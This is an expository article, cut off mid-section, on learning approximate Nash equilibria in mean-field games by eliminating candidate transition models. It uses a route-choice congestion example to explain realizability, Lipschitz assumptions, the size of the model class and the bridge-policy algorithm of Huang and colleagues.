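# Learning Nash equilibria by eliminating candidate models of an unknown multi-agent environment

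## Finding an equilibrium when the game's dynamics are unknown

Model elimination is a method for finding a Nash equilibrium when the learner does not know how the game responds to the players' actions. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The learner starts with a list of candidate models and assumes that one of them is true. It collects data from play, eliminates the candidates that fit the data badly, and stops once it can guarantee that some policy is close to an equilibrium. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. Most known results about the method are theorems on how much data is enough.

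The most complete results concern games with a very large number of interchangeable players, such as drivers in traffic or traders in a market. *On the Statistical Efficiency of Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Yardim and He, 2023) bounds the amount of data such games require without strongly restricting their structure. *Model-Based RL for Mean-Field Games …* (Huang, He and Krause, 2024) reduces this amount to what a modest number of one-player problems would require.

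### States, policies and equilibria

A Markov game is played over a fixed number of steps, H, called its horizon. At each step, every player is in some state and chooses an action. A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function gives each player's reward. Both depend only on the current states and actions of all the players, not on earlier ones, which is what "Markov" means. A policy π describes how a player behaves: πₕ(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s at step h. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run of the game, and a player's return is the sum of that player's rewards along it. Unless stated otherwise, the learner knows the reward function and lacks only the transition model.

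If there is just one player, the game is a Markov decision process, and solving it means finding the policy with the highest expected return. With several players, a policy's return depends on what the others do, so no policy is best on its own. Game theorists instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy (one policy for each player) in which no player can raise their own expected return by switching while the others keep to theirs. With finite data, a learner can usually only approximate an equilibrium. The Nash gap measures the error as the most that any one player can gain by deviating. It is zero at an equilibrium, and a joint policy whose gap in the true game is at most ε is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. The learner must return such a policy with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few trajectories as possible.

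### The mean-field game

A game with many agents soon becomes too big to explore. Twenty agents with ten possible states each have 10²⁰ possible joint states. If the agents are interchangeable, though, most of that detail is irrelevant. For example, the delay a driver faces in a queue depends on how many cars are ahead, not who is in them. A mean-field game is the limit of infinitely many identical agents, where the others affect each agent only through the state density μₕ, the share of the population in each state at step h.

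When all agents follow the same policy π, the density evolves by a fixed rule:

μₕ₊₁(s′) = Σ μₕ(s) · πₕ(a | s) · Pₕ(s′ | s, a, μₕ), summed over all states s and actions a.

The share of agents who land in s′ is the share in s, times the fraction of those who choose a, times the fraction of those who then land in s′, summed over all s and a. The density appears twice on the right-hand side, first as the share of agents in s and again inside the transition probabilities P, because crowding changes where agents end up.

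Now let one agent follow a different policy, π̃, while everyone else stays with π. A single agent among infinitely many carries no weight, so the density remains the one that π produces. The lone agent's expected return is

J(π̃; π) = E[ r₁(s₁, a₁, μ₁) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H, μ_H) ],

where the agent's actions come from π̃ and the densities μ₁, …, μ_H from π. The Nash gap of π is then the largest value of J(π̃; π) − J(π; π) over all deviations π̃, and π is an equilibrium if that value is zero. One policy is enough to describe such an equilibrium, because all agents share it. At least one exists, as Huang and colleagues proved in the 2023 paper, provided that the transition probabilities and rewards do not change too abruptly with the density.

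The mean-field limit is an approximation because real populations are finite. If N agents all play an equilibrium of the mean-field game, the most that one of them can gain by deviating shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Huang and colleagues rely on this known result in their 2024 paper. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 cuts the bound on this gain by a factor of ten.

### A route-choice game

The running example is a small game in which a large population of drivers travels to the same destination each morning. At step 1, each driver chooses route A or route B. At step 2, the driver is on that route and has no decision to make. At step 3, the driver is either on time, for a reward of 1, or late, for a reward of 0. Let x be the share of drivers on A. A driver on A arrives on time with probability 1 − θx, and a driver on B with probability 1 − (1 − x)/2, so drivers on either route are more likely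 to be late as more of them take it. The learner is given the formula for B but not the value of θ, which determines how quickly A becomes congested. Its four candidate models have θ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

Where is the equilibrium? It cannot have everyone on B, because A would then be empty and certain to be on time, against one chance in two on B. Nor can it have everyone on A, where the chance of arriving on time would be 1 − θ, against certainty on an empty B. So drivers use both roads, and the two must be equally good, or drivers on the worse one would gain by switching. Setting the chances equal gives

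1 − θx = 1 − (1 − x)/2, hence 2θx = 1 − x, hence x = 1/(1 + 2θ).

The four candidates therefore have equilibrium shares of 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/3.

To compute the Nash gap, suppose the population takes A with probability x and a lone driver takes it with probability y. The lone driver's return is y(1 − θx) + (1 − y)(1 + x)/2, and the best reply is always to take the better road for certain. If A is better by d, a driver who follows the population policy gains (1 − x)d by always taking A, because that driver would otherwise be on B with probability 1 − x. If B is better by d, the gain is xd. For example, when θ = 0.5 and x = 2/5, A is on time with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.7, so the gap is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The last column below gives the gap of the policy x = 2/5 under each candidate.

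| θ | Equilibrium share on A | Chance of being on time at that equilibrium | Nash gap of x = 2/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2/3 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 2/5 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

### Why the data depend on what everyone else plays

The learner can find out about θ only by observing drivers' trips, and what it observes depends on which routes the whole population takes. If everyone takes B and the learner sends a single driver down A, the share on A is x = 0, so that driver arrives on time with probability 1 − θ · 0 = 1, whatever θ is. All four candidates fit this result equally well, however many times the trip is repeated. If the whole population takes A instead, the candidates predict on-time probabilities of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which a few dozen trips will usually tell apart. The learner must therefore explore by changing the population's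 behavior as well as the single driver's, whereas in a one-player problem it only has to change its own actions.

The learner has that power in both mean-field papers. In the setup Huang and colleagues described in 2023, a central controller gives one policy, π, to the population and another, π̃, to a single representative agent, then receives that agent's trajectory. The policy π is the population policy, which the 2024 paper calls the reference policy. The representative is the deviating agent, although π̃ may equal π. The learner never observes the density directly. This does not matter in the route game, because the policy determines x, but in a longer game the later densities depend on the unknown transitions, and each candidate model predicts its own densities. This setup requires less of the environment than much of the earlier work on mean-field games, which assumed a simulator that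 could generate trajectories under any density, even one that no policy could produce.

The deviating agent is needed because whether a policy is an equilibrium depends partly on the payoffs of actions that nobody takes under it. Suppose the route game has a third road, C, on which the chance of being on time is either 0.5 or 0.9 regardless of traffic, and let θ be 0.5. The population splits evenly between A and B, and each driver is on time with probability 0.75. Drivers who follow the population policy never use C, so their trajectories fit both possibilities equally well. If the chance on C is 0.5, the even split is an equilibrium, but if it is 0.9, a driver gains 0.15 by switching to C. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, described the general case, in which each player's beliefs are correct along the path of play and possibly wrong off it, and repeated play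 never contradicts them. Telling the two possibilities apart requires data from drivers who take C. Huang and colleagues make this point precise in a lemma from the 2023 paper, which bounds the error in a model's estimate of the gain from deviating by the model's prediction errors on two sets of trajectories, those of an agent that deviates and those of an agent that conforms.

### Why the true model can stay unknown

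The learner does not have to explore everything, as the table above shows. Suppose that ε = 0.1. The policy x = 2/5 has a gap below 0.1 under every candidate except θ = 0.25, so a learner that has ruled out 0.25 can return this policy without determining whether θ is 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

A lemma in the 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues covers the general case. Suppose π is an approximate equilibrium of one model, and a second model makes nearly the same predictions for every possible deviating agent while the population plays π. Then π is also an approximate equilibrium of the second model, with an error proportional to the sum of the two approximation errors. This is because if the models' predictions for an agent under π are close, then so are their values of J(π̃; π) for every deviation π̃, their values of J(π; π), and the differences between the two. The result holds even if the models'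 predictions differ completely when the population plays something else.

In an extreme variant of the route game, B is always on time, however full. Everyone taking B is then an equilibrium for every θ, so the learner can return it without a single trip. The population policy that hides θ does no harm here, because this equilibrium does not depend on θ.

The learner's ability to experiment matters here. In *Bayesian Learning of Parametric Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, Lambrecht and Laurière (2026) study an observer who controls nobody and watches a population that is already at equilibrium. They show that any two parameter values that would produce the same observations also share their equilibria. Besides some technical conditions, the theorem requires the transition probabilities to be the same for every parameter value. It therefore covers uncertainty about rewards, but not about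 transition probabilities, which the learner does not know in the route game.

### The elimination loop

Leaving the details of each step aside, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Start with every candidate in the model class.
2. Choose a population policy, using the candidates that remain.
3. Let the population play it, and record trajectories of one agent, which sometimes conforms and sometimes makes the deviation on which the remaining candidates disagree most.
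4. Discard the candidates under which the recorded transitions are much less probable than under the best-fitting one.
5. Compute the Nash gap of the population policy in the candidates that survive. If it is at most ε in all of them, it is at most ε in the true model, which is one of them, and the learner returns the policy.
6. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the shorter list. If a single candidate is left, return its equilibrium.

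The 2024 algorithm of Huang and colleagues simplifies step 5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the surviving models' predictions nearly match for everything that can happen under the current population policy. Checking the gap in one randomly chosen surviving model is then enough.

Suppose that the true value in the route game is θ = 0.5, that ε = 0.1, and that the learner has the population play x = 2/5. The learner sends the observed driver down A, because all the candidates make the same predictions about B. The chance of being late on A is 0.4θ, so the learner should expect about 20 late arrivals in a hundred trips, whereas the candidates θ = 0.25, 0.75 and 1 predict 10, 30 and 40. A record of 20 fits θ = 1 worst, then θ = 0.25, then θ = 0.75. The learner can stop once it has eliminated θ = 1 and θ = 0.25, even though 0.5 and 0.75 both remain.

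### Ancestors in single-agent learning

Researchers eliminated candidate environments in single-agent problems before applying the method to games. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Models*, Dyagilev, Mannor and Shimkin (2008) used it for Markov decision processes that differ in a parameter with finitely many possible values. Their motivating example was a set of N queues with room for 100 customers each. The system has 100ᴺ states, but 2N arrival and service rates determine all its transition probabilities, so estimating each state separately would be wasteful. The algorithm drops a parameter value once another value makes the observed history sufficiently more likely (180 times, for four candidates and δ = 0.05). Among the remaining values, it acts on the one with the highest predicted return from the current state. They proved that the number of steps at which the algorithm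 follows a clearly suboptimal policy grows linearly with the number of candidates, up to a logarithmic factor, and does not depend on the number of states or actions.

*The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) removes the Markov assumption. Its environments may depend on the entire past, so the same situation never comes up twice and the learner cannot estimate transition frequencies. Instead, the learner eliminates an environment when the rewards received differ too much from those the environment predicts. To explore, it follows the policy whose predicted returns differ most between any two remaining environments. It stops exploring when no such difference exceeds ε/4, however many environments remain. The mean-field algorithms also choose experiments by the size of the disagreement and can stop without identifying the true environment.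 With N candidates, the learner is near-optimal at all but about N log² N steps. The paper also gives a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors, so for arbitrary environments no learner can avoid a number of suboptimal steps roughly proportional to N.

That makes learning slow when the list has millions of entries. In *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) replaced the number of candidates with its logarithm, but their bound also depends on the witness rank, which roughly counts how many different situations the learner must visit to rule out all the wrong models. They showed that some such quantity is necessary by constructing a class of Kᴴ⁻¹ models, with K actions and horizon H, on which every algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to the size of the class. With two actions and 21 steps, the class contains about a million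 models.

The stopping rule of Sun and colleagues works for single-agent problems but not for finding equilibria in games. Each round, the learner picks the surviving model with the highest predicted return and tries that model's best policy. Because the true model is among the survivors, the predicted return is at least as high as any achievable return. If the policy's actual return roughly matches the prediction, the policy must be near-optimal, and the learner stops. In a game, comparing these two returns can't establish whether a policy is an equilibrium. The even split between A and B returns exactly the predicted 0.75, but a driver might still do better on C.

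*Towards General Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) was the first of these works to use elimination to find equilibria, in two-player games where one player wins what the other loses. Its algorithm picks a surviving model that is optimistic for the first player, then another that is pessimistic about the opponent's reply, and stops when actual play agrees with both. The 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues extended the idea to mean-field games. Its algorithm draws a model at random from those that fit, uses that model's equilibrium as the population policy, and has the deviating agent try the deviation that looks most profitable under any model that fits. It recomputes the set of fitting models from the full class every round, so a model that drops out can return. The 2024 algorithm by Huang and colleagues eliminates models permanently and chooses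 the population policies so that, with high probability, each round either ends the search or removes at least half of the remaining candidates.

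## Choosing the class of candidate models

The elimination loop can only remove models, so the learner must first choose which candidates to include. Only the transitions are unknown, so each candidate specifies just the transition probabilities for every step, state, action and density. In both mean-field papers, Huang and colleagues assume that the class contains the true model and that every candidate's predictions change gradually with the density. A larger class is more likely to contain the true model, but it increases the amount of data that the theorems require.

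### Realizability

Realizability is the assumption that the true model M* belongs to the class M. The stopping rule works only if this assumption holds and M* is never eliminated.

The learner is unlikely to eliminate the true model because it drops a candidate only when another fits the data much better. For any wrong candidate, consider the ratio of the probability it gives the recorded transitions to the probability the true model gives them. Over data generated by the true model, this ratio averages at most 1, so it reaches 80 with probability at most 1/80. With four candidates, the probability that the ratio reaches 80 for any of them is then at most 4/80, or 0.05. In general, if the learner drops a candidate only when the best-fitting one makes the data more than |M|/δ times as probable, it keeps the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. The 2024 algorithm of Huang and colleagues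 uses a larger threshold, HT|M|/δ, because it repeats the comparison after each of up to T batches of data, and each batch covers all H steps.

If the true model is missing from the list, this argument protects nothing, and the loop may return an equilibrium of a wrong model.

### Lipschitz continuity

The other assumption limits how fast predictions change with the density. Let μ and μ′ be the densities that two policies produce at step h under some model in the class. Then for every state s and action a,

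‖Pₕ(· | s, a, μ) − Pₕ(· | s, a, μ′)‖₁ ≤ L_T ‖μ − μ′‖₁,

|rₕ(s, a, μ) − rₕ(s, a, μ′)| ≤ L_r ‖μ − μ′‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all states. The constant L_T bounds the sensitivity of the transitions and L_r that of the rewards.

In the route game, only the move from step 2 to step 3 depends on the density. If the share on A changes from x to x′, the share on B changes by the same amount in the other direction, so the densities are 2|x − x′| apart. For a driver on A, the chances of being late and of being on time each change by θ|x − x′|, so the predictions are 2θ|x − x′| apart. The ratio of the distance between predictions to the distance between densities is therefore θ for a driver on A, and it is 1/2 for a driver on B. A single candidate has L_T equal to the larger of θ and 1/2, and the class of four has L_T = 1 because it includes the candidate with θ = 1. The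 reward for arriving on time does not depend on the density, so L_r = 0.

The 2023 paper imposes these inequalities on all densities, the 2024 paper only on those that some policy can produce. The difference matters at step 3 of the route game. If θ = 0.5, the share of drivers who arrive on time is

x(1 − x/2) + (1 − x)(1 + x)/2 = 1/2 + x − x²,

which lies between 1/2 and 3/4 for every x. Suppose the game went on, and drivers then looked for parking in a lot that fills up with those who came on time. The 2024 assumption would restrict the parking probabilities only for shares between 1/2 and 3/4. What would happen if everyone were on time is irrelevant, because no policy leads there.

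One benefit of continuity is that an equilibrium exists. Suppose instead that A is always on time when at most half of the drivers use it and always late when more do, while B is on time with probability 1/2 regardless of how many use it. When at most half of the drivers use A, those on B gain by switching to A, and when more than half use A, those on A gain by switching to B. No policy has a Nash gap below 0.25, so a learner with ε = 0.1 could never find a policy that meets its target.

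Continuity rules this out. The existence proof in the 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues starts from any policy, computes the density it produces, and evaluates each action against that density. It then shifts the policy toward the better actions, with a quadratic penalty on the size of the shift. With this penalty, a small change in the starting policy changes the result only slightly, whereas jumping straight to the best action could switch the result from one road to the other. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of this kind leaves at least one policy unchanged. No shift can improve that policy, so it is an equilibrium.

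The proof requires only continuity, but the size of the constants affects how much data is needed, because they limit how errors spread. If two models predict slightly different densities at one step, they can disagree more at the next, because the density affects both the share of agents in each state and the transition probabilities. The disagreement can grow by a factor of up to 1 + L_T per step, on top of any new errors. With L_T = 0.5, that is a factor of about 3,300 over 20 steps.

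### Contractivity and monotonicity

Most earlier work on learning in mean-field games made stronger assumptions, such as contractivity. Contractivity is a property of the map that takes a density, finds a best reply to it, and returns the density that results if everyone adopts that reply. The map is a contraction if it brings any two densities closer together by at least a fixed factor. There is then exactly one equilibrium density, and repeatedly applying the map leads to it from any starting point.

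The route game has only one equilibrium for each θ, yet it fails this test. If θ = 0.5 and 40% of drivers are on A, A is the better road, so everyone's best reply is to take A. Then B is better and everyone moves to B, then back to A, and so on forever. Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same behavior in a game where agents go left or right and are penalized for being where others are. They proved that it is typical of games with finitely many states and actions. If the best replies come from a finite set of policies, as they do when agents always pick one best action, the map either returns the same density for every input or is not even Lipschitz continuous.

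Researchers usually restore the contraction by adding a bonus for randomness (entropy) to the objective, weighted by a temperature η, so that the best reply shifts smoothly between actions. In the route game, A is better than B by d = 1/2 − (θ + 1/2)x, and the smoothed reply takes A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/η)). This probability changes at most (θ + 1/2)/(4η) times as fast as x, so the map is a contraction if η is above (θ + 1/2)/4. For θ = 1 the threshold is 0.375. At that temperature, though, the smoothed equilibrium puts about 42% of drivers on A instead of a third, and its Nash gap in the original game is about 0.05, which is too large for a learner with ε = 0.01.

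*Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) studies games without a final step, in which agents maximize their long-run average reward. Besides a high temperature, its theorem requires the transitions to depend only weakly on the agent's own state and action and on the population. The constant that measures this dependence must be smaller than the amount of probability that all transitions have in common. In the paper's example, users of a network choose between a reliable, expensive route and a cheap one, and everyone's connection gets worse as more users have a bad one. The constant is 0.20, below the common probability of 0.68, and the temperature is 2.0, above the threshold of 0.79. Repeated replies reach the equilibrium in 20 rounds.

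Contractivity also rules out every game with several equilibrium densities. Cui and Koeppl give the example of a herd that must settle on one of several hunting grounds. Gathering at any one of them can be an equilibrium, since no animal gains by leaving to hunt alone.

A milder form of contraction allows such games. It requires only that two different starting densities move closer together when the population follows a fixed policy. *Learning in Herding Mean Field Games* (2024) assumes a condition of this type instead of the stronger one. In the 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, a step-by-step version is optional. Without it, their bound on the number of trajectories contains the square of ((1 + L_T)ᴴ − 1)/L_T, which is about 6,650 when L_T = 0.5 and H = 20. If densities move closer by a factor L_Γ < 1 at each step, the term being squared becomes 1 + L_T/(1 − L_Γ), which is 6 when L_Γ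 = 0.9. The 2024 bound does not have the exponential multiplier even without contraction.

Monotonicity is a condition on rewards, which Lasry and Lions introduced in 2007. In the version that *Generalization in Mean Field Games by Learning Master Policies* (2021) uses, the reward is the sum of a part that depends on the agent's state and action and a part r_M(s, μ) that depends on the state and the density. The condition is that

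Σ (μ(s) − μ′(s)) · (r_M(s, μ) − r_M(s, μ′)) < 0, summed over all states s,

for any two different densities μ and μ′. Roughly, a state pays less when more agents are in it. For a given initial distribution, there is then at most one equilibrium density, and simple learning rules such as fictitious play, in which agents keep replying to the average of past behavior, converge to it.

The condition excludes the herd, whose members benefit from being near each other. As *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* (2024) notes, the proofs usually also require the transitions to be independent of the density, so L_T = 0. Crowding can then affect agents' rewards but not their transitions, so learning the transitions is a one-player problem.

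The route game as described so far violates this requirement, but a small change to the description fixes this. The game now ends at step 2, and each driver's reward is their chance of being on time. The transitions no longer depend on the density, and the sum above equals −(θ + 1/2)(x − x′)², which is negative. This works because nothing happens after step 3. If late drivers then crowded another road, their number would affect later transitions, and the learner would have to model that effect.

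The two assumptions of Huang and colleagues allow both the herd and crowding that changes the transitions, but they don't provide a simple way to compute equilibria. Contractivity and monotonicity each come with an iteration that finds an equilibrium, whereas the elimination algorithms assume a subroutine that solves any fully known model.

### What the learner can sample

The guarantees also depend on which experiments the learner can run. In the mean-field papers, each query returns one trajectory of the deviating agent, under the densities that the chosen population policy produces. Much of the earlier literature uses more powerful simulators. The one in Akbaş and colleagues accepts any state, action and density, and returns a reward and a next state. With this simulator, a learner doesn't have to work out how to reach a state or which policy would produce a certain density. In the route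 game with parking, it could query the outcome for a driver who arrives on time along with everyone else. A learner restricted to trajectories could not create this situation if θ = 0.5, but it doesn't need to, because the Nash gap of a policy depends only on the densities that the policy itself produces.

Even so, the learner must be able to change the behavior of the whole population. This is realistic if a central controller sets every agent's policy during training, as a company might do with a fleet of delivery robots or a simulated market. After training, the agents can follow the equilibrium policy without further coordination. It is unrealistic for commuters, since no authority can send a whole city down road A for a morning to measure θ. Other methods need less control. *Oracle-free Reinforcement Learning in Mean-Field Games along a Single Sample Path* (2022) presents a method that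 learns from one continuing trajectory, without a simulator for arbitrary densities, under Lipschitz conditions on the transitions. Akbaş and colleagues also mention results for finitely many agents who learn independently, with no control over the population, but these are for smoothed equilibria and rely on contraction.

### How the size of the class enters

The theorems depend on log|M| rather than |M| because the elimination margin grows logarithmically with the number of candidates. In the route game with true value θ = 0.5 and x = 2/5, each trip down A increases the log-likelihood lead of θ = 0.5 over θ = 1 by about 0.09 on average. With four candidates and δ = 0.05, the lead must reach log 80, or 4.4, which takes about 50 trips. With a million candidates, it must reach log 20,000,000, or 16.8, which takes about 180. A learner who doubts that a short list contains the truth can therefore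 use a much longer one without a proportional increase in trips. The 2024 bound also depends on a quantity called the partial eluder dimension, which measures how hard the candidates are to tell apart.

Many natural classes are infinite. If the learner knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1, it can replace the interval with a finite cover, a set of models such that every model in the class is close to one of them. Every θ is within 0.01 of one of the 50 values 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99, so the closest model's predicted chance of being late on A is off by at most 0.01. The logarithm of the number of models is 3.9, and a grid ten times finer raises it only to 6.2. The true θ will usually fall between two grid points, so realizability holds only approximately. The grid must be so fine that the learner could hardly distinguish the true value from the nearest grid point using the data it plans to collect.

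In a mean-field game, covers can become too large when the learner assumes nothing about the form of the transitions. In a one-player problem with S states and A actions, a model is a table with one distribution over next states for each step, state and action. Even for the class of all such tables, log|M| grows only polynomially with S, A and H. A model of a mean-field game needs a separate table for each density. Lipschitz continuity forces the tables for nearby densities to be similar but places little restriction on those for densities far apart, so log|M| can grow in proportion to the number of densities that are far apart from one another.

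The number of possible densities is exponential in the number of states. If the population share in each state is a multiple of ten percentage points, there are 11 possible densities over two states, 92,378 over ten and about 20 million over twenty. This qualifies a main claim of the 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues, that tabular mean-field games (finitely many states and actions, with no further structure) are learnable from a number of trajectories polynomial in S, A and H. The bound has log|M| as a separate factor, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge can be exponential for the unrestricted class. In that case the theorem gives no useful guarantee, but it does not show that learning is impossible.

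The learner can avoid the problem by restricting how the density enters the model. If a fixed number of parameters determines all the transitions, log|M| is roughly proportional to that number. With d parameters like θ, each on the grid of 50 values, log|M| is 3.9d. The same reasoning applies to a neural network that takes the state, action and density as inputs. The density adds S numbers to the input, so the network may need more weights as S grows, but not exponentially more.

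Alternatively, the transitions may depend on the density only through a summary. Suppose that states are numbers, such as positions along a road, and that agents respond only to the average position. The model then needs one table for each distinguishable value of the average. If 11 values are enough, a model with ten states needs 11 tables instead of 92,378, and log|M| is again polynomial in S, A and H. A similar restriction could apply to traffic. If the delay on each of ten roads depends only on the share of drivers using that road, the model needs ten curves, which take 110 numbers at 11 points each.

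Such restrictions make realizability harder to satisfy. If an accident on one road slows traffic on the next, every model that gives each road a separate curve is wrong, no matter how finely the learner covers the class.

### Unknown rewards

The learner may not know the rewards either. Each candidate is then a pair of a reward function and a transition model, and realizability requires the true pair to be among the candidates. In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues describe how the algorithm changes. The learner records rewards along with transitions and includes both in the likelihood. It also counts differences in predicted rewards when it measures the distance between two models, which affects the choice of experiments and of population policies. The complexity measure must also cover both rewards and transitions. Huang and colleagues give only an informal sketch and state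 no separate theorem, though they expect the proof to carry over.

Including several candidate reward functions increases log|M| only modestly. If any of R reward functions can go with any of the transition models, the class is R times as large and log|M| rises by log R. Suppose road A may have a toll worth 0.2 of an on-time arrival. The four candidates become eight, and log|M| rises from 1.4 to 2.1. With θ = 0.5, the toll reduces the equilibrium share on A from 1/2 to 3/10. The toll is also much easier to learn than θ, because one trip by a single driver on A shows whether it exists, even when everyone else is on B and the trip gives no information about congestion.

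## Choosing population policies so that few rounds are needed

The learner keeps the population's policy fixed during a round while it eliminates candidates, then chooses a policy for the next round. A poor choice can waste that round. For example, if every driver in the route game takes B, all four values of θ remain possible, however many trips the learner records. Huang and colleagues' 2024 algorithm, Model Elimination via Bridge Policy, chooses policies so that, with high probability, each round either removes at least half of the remaining candidates or ends the search with an approximate equilibrium.

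*Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) studies a learner that cannot choose population policies because it has only a fixed set of past data. It bounds the Nash gap of the policy the learner finds, provided that the data cover the relevant behavior well enough. Its conclusion says that a version that collects its own data would need new criteria for exploring both the population's behavior and individual deviations. Model Elimination via Bridge Policy uses such a criterion, based on counting how many candidate models agree under each population policy.

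### The local alignment lemma

The algorithm can stop early because an approximate equilibrium of one model is also an approximate equilibrium of any model that makes nearly the same predictions under that equilibrium policy. In a talk on the paper, Huang and colleagues call this the local alignment lemma. The alignment is local because the models only have to agree under this one population policy.

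The conditional model distance d(M, M′ | π) measures how much the predictions of M and M′ differ for a single deviating agent while the population plays π. At each step, we sum the absolute differences between the two models' next-state probabilities over all next states, with each model using its own predicted population density. The distance is the largest expected total over the H steps, across all deviations and with trajectories drawn from either M or M′. In the route game, the candidates θ and θ′ differ only about road A, so the deviation that maximizes the distance is to take A with probability 1. The chances of being late and of being on time each differ by |θ − θ′|x, so the distance is 2|θ − θ′|x.

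Suppose that the Nash gap of π in M is at most ε₁, and that d(M, M′ | π) is at most ε₂. Then the Nash gap of π in M′ is at most

ε₁ + 2(1 + L_r H) ε₂,

where L_r bounds how fast rewards change with the density, and returns lie between 0 and 1. To see why, take any deviation π̃, and write J for returns in M and J′ for returns in M′. The gain from deviating in M′ is

J′(π̃; π) − J′(π; π) = [J(π̃; π) − J(π; π)] + [J′(π̃; π) − J(π̃; π)] + [J(π; π) − J′(π; π)].

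The first bracket is the gain from deviating in M, which is at most ε₁. The other two each compare one agent's return in the two models. The agent may reach different states in the two models, which changes its expected return by at most ε₂ because no return exceeds 1. Its reward in the same state may also differ, because the density differs between the models. The density is the distribution of an agent that conforms to π, so it differs by at most ε₂ at any step. Rewards then differ by at most L_r ε₂ per step, or L_r H ε₂ over the game. Each of these two brackets is therefore at most (1 + L_r H) ε₂, which gives the result. The underlying comparison of gains in two models comes from *On the Statistical Efficiency of Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023).

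The bound is loose. In the route game with x = 2/5, the candidates θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.75 are 0.2 apart, so the lemma guarantees only that their Nash gaps differ by at most 0.4. The actual gaps are 0.06 and 0. Since the algorithm's tolerances come from this bound, they are stricter than necessary for many games.

The lemma also implies that if π has a small gap in M and a large one in M′, the two models must differ noticeably while the population plays π, so the learner can distinguish them using trajectories collected under π. If the learner plays an equilibrium of some candidate and finds that it is far from an equilibrium of the true game, it can use the same data to rule out that candidate and every other candidate that makes nearly the same predictions under this policy. The learner should therefore play an equilibrium of a candidate that has many others close to it under that policy.

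### Central models and the outer loop

Given a population policy π and a small tolerance ε₀, two candidates are neighbors if their conditional distance under π is at most ε₀. Every candidate counts as its own neighbor. The central model is the candidate with the most neighbors. It depends on π, because models that agree under one population policy may disagree under another.

Each round of the algorithm, the outer loop, goes as follows.

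1. If only one candidate is left, return its equilibrium.
2. Among all population policies, find the one whose central model has the fewest neighbors.
3. If these neighbors make up at most half of the remaining candidates, have the population play this policy and eliminate candidates. Then start the next round.
4. Otherwise, construct a bridge policy, which is a population policy that is approximately an equilibrium of its own central model. Have the population play it and eliminate candidates.
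5. Pick one surviving candidate at random and compute the Nash gap of the bridge policy in it. If the gap is at most 3ε/4, return the bridge policy. Otherwise, start the next round.

Only the elimination in steps 3 and 4 requires data; the other steps are calculations with fully specified models. The elimination keeps the true model with high probability and continues until every remaining model is within a second, smaller tolerance ε̃ of the true model under the policy being played.

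### Halving a scattered class

The class is called scattered if, under some population policy, even the central model has at most half of the remaining candidates as neighbors. After one round with this policy, every surviving candidate is within ε̃ of the true model. Since ε̃ is smaller than ε₀, every survivor is a neighbor of the true model. The true model has no more neighbors than the central model, so the round removes at least half of the candidates.

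The best policy would give the true model the fewest neighbors, but the true model is unknown. The learner therefore chooses the policy that minimizes the largest number of neighbors any candidate has. The round then removes at least half of the class, whichever candidate is true.

The four candidates in the route game, θ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, form a scattered class. For ε = 0.1, the tolerance ε₀ is about 0.0018. When a fraction x of drivers take A, candidates with adjacent values of θ are 0.5x apart, which exceeds ε₀ once x reaches 0.4%. Each candidate's only neighbor among the four is then itself, and a single round leaves only the true θ.

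In this example, the rule treats x = 0.01 and x = 1 as equally good, since each candidate has one neighbor under both. But if θ = 0.5, the learner needs about 300 times as many trips to rule out θ = 0.75 at x = 0.01 as at x = 1, because so few drivers are late. The guarantee allows for such choices, but a practical learner would prefer the policy under which the candidates differ more. The algorithm also has no stopping test for a scattered class. Once the learner has ruled out θ = 0.25, the policy x = 2/5 is good enough for ε = 0.1, but the algorithm continues until it has identified θ. A learner could avoid this without collecting more data by checking whether some policy has a gap of at most ε in every surviving model.

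### When most candidates agree under every policy

The harder case is a concentrated class, in which the central model has more than half of the candidates as neighbors under every population policy. No policy is then guaranteed to eliminate half of the candidates.

A new class of three models for the route game is an example. The chance of being late on B is (1 − x)/2, as before. The models differ about the chance of being late on A:

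- in model 1, it is x/2, as for θ = 0.5;
- in model 2, it is x/2 + max(0, x − 0.6), so A gets much worse once more than 60% of drivers use it;
- in model 3, it is x/2 + max(0, 0.4 − x), so A is also bad when few drivers use it, perhaps because the city only clears snow from busy roads.

| Share on A | Late on A in model 1 | Late on A in model 2 | Late on A in model 3 | Models that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
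| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 and 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | all three |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 and 3 |

At every x, at least two of the three models agree, so the central model always has at least two neighbors, more than half of the three. If the population plays x = 0.8 and model 1 is true, the learner removes only model 2. It would then have to play a policy such as x = 0.2 to remove model 3.

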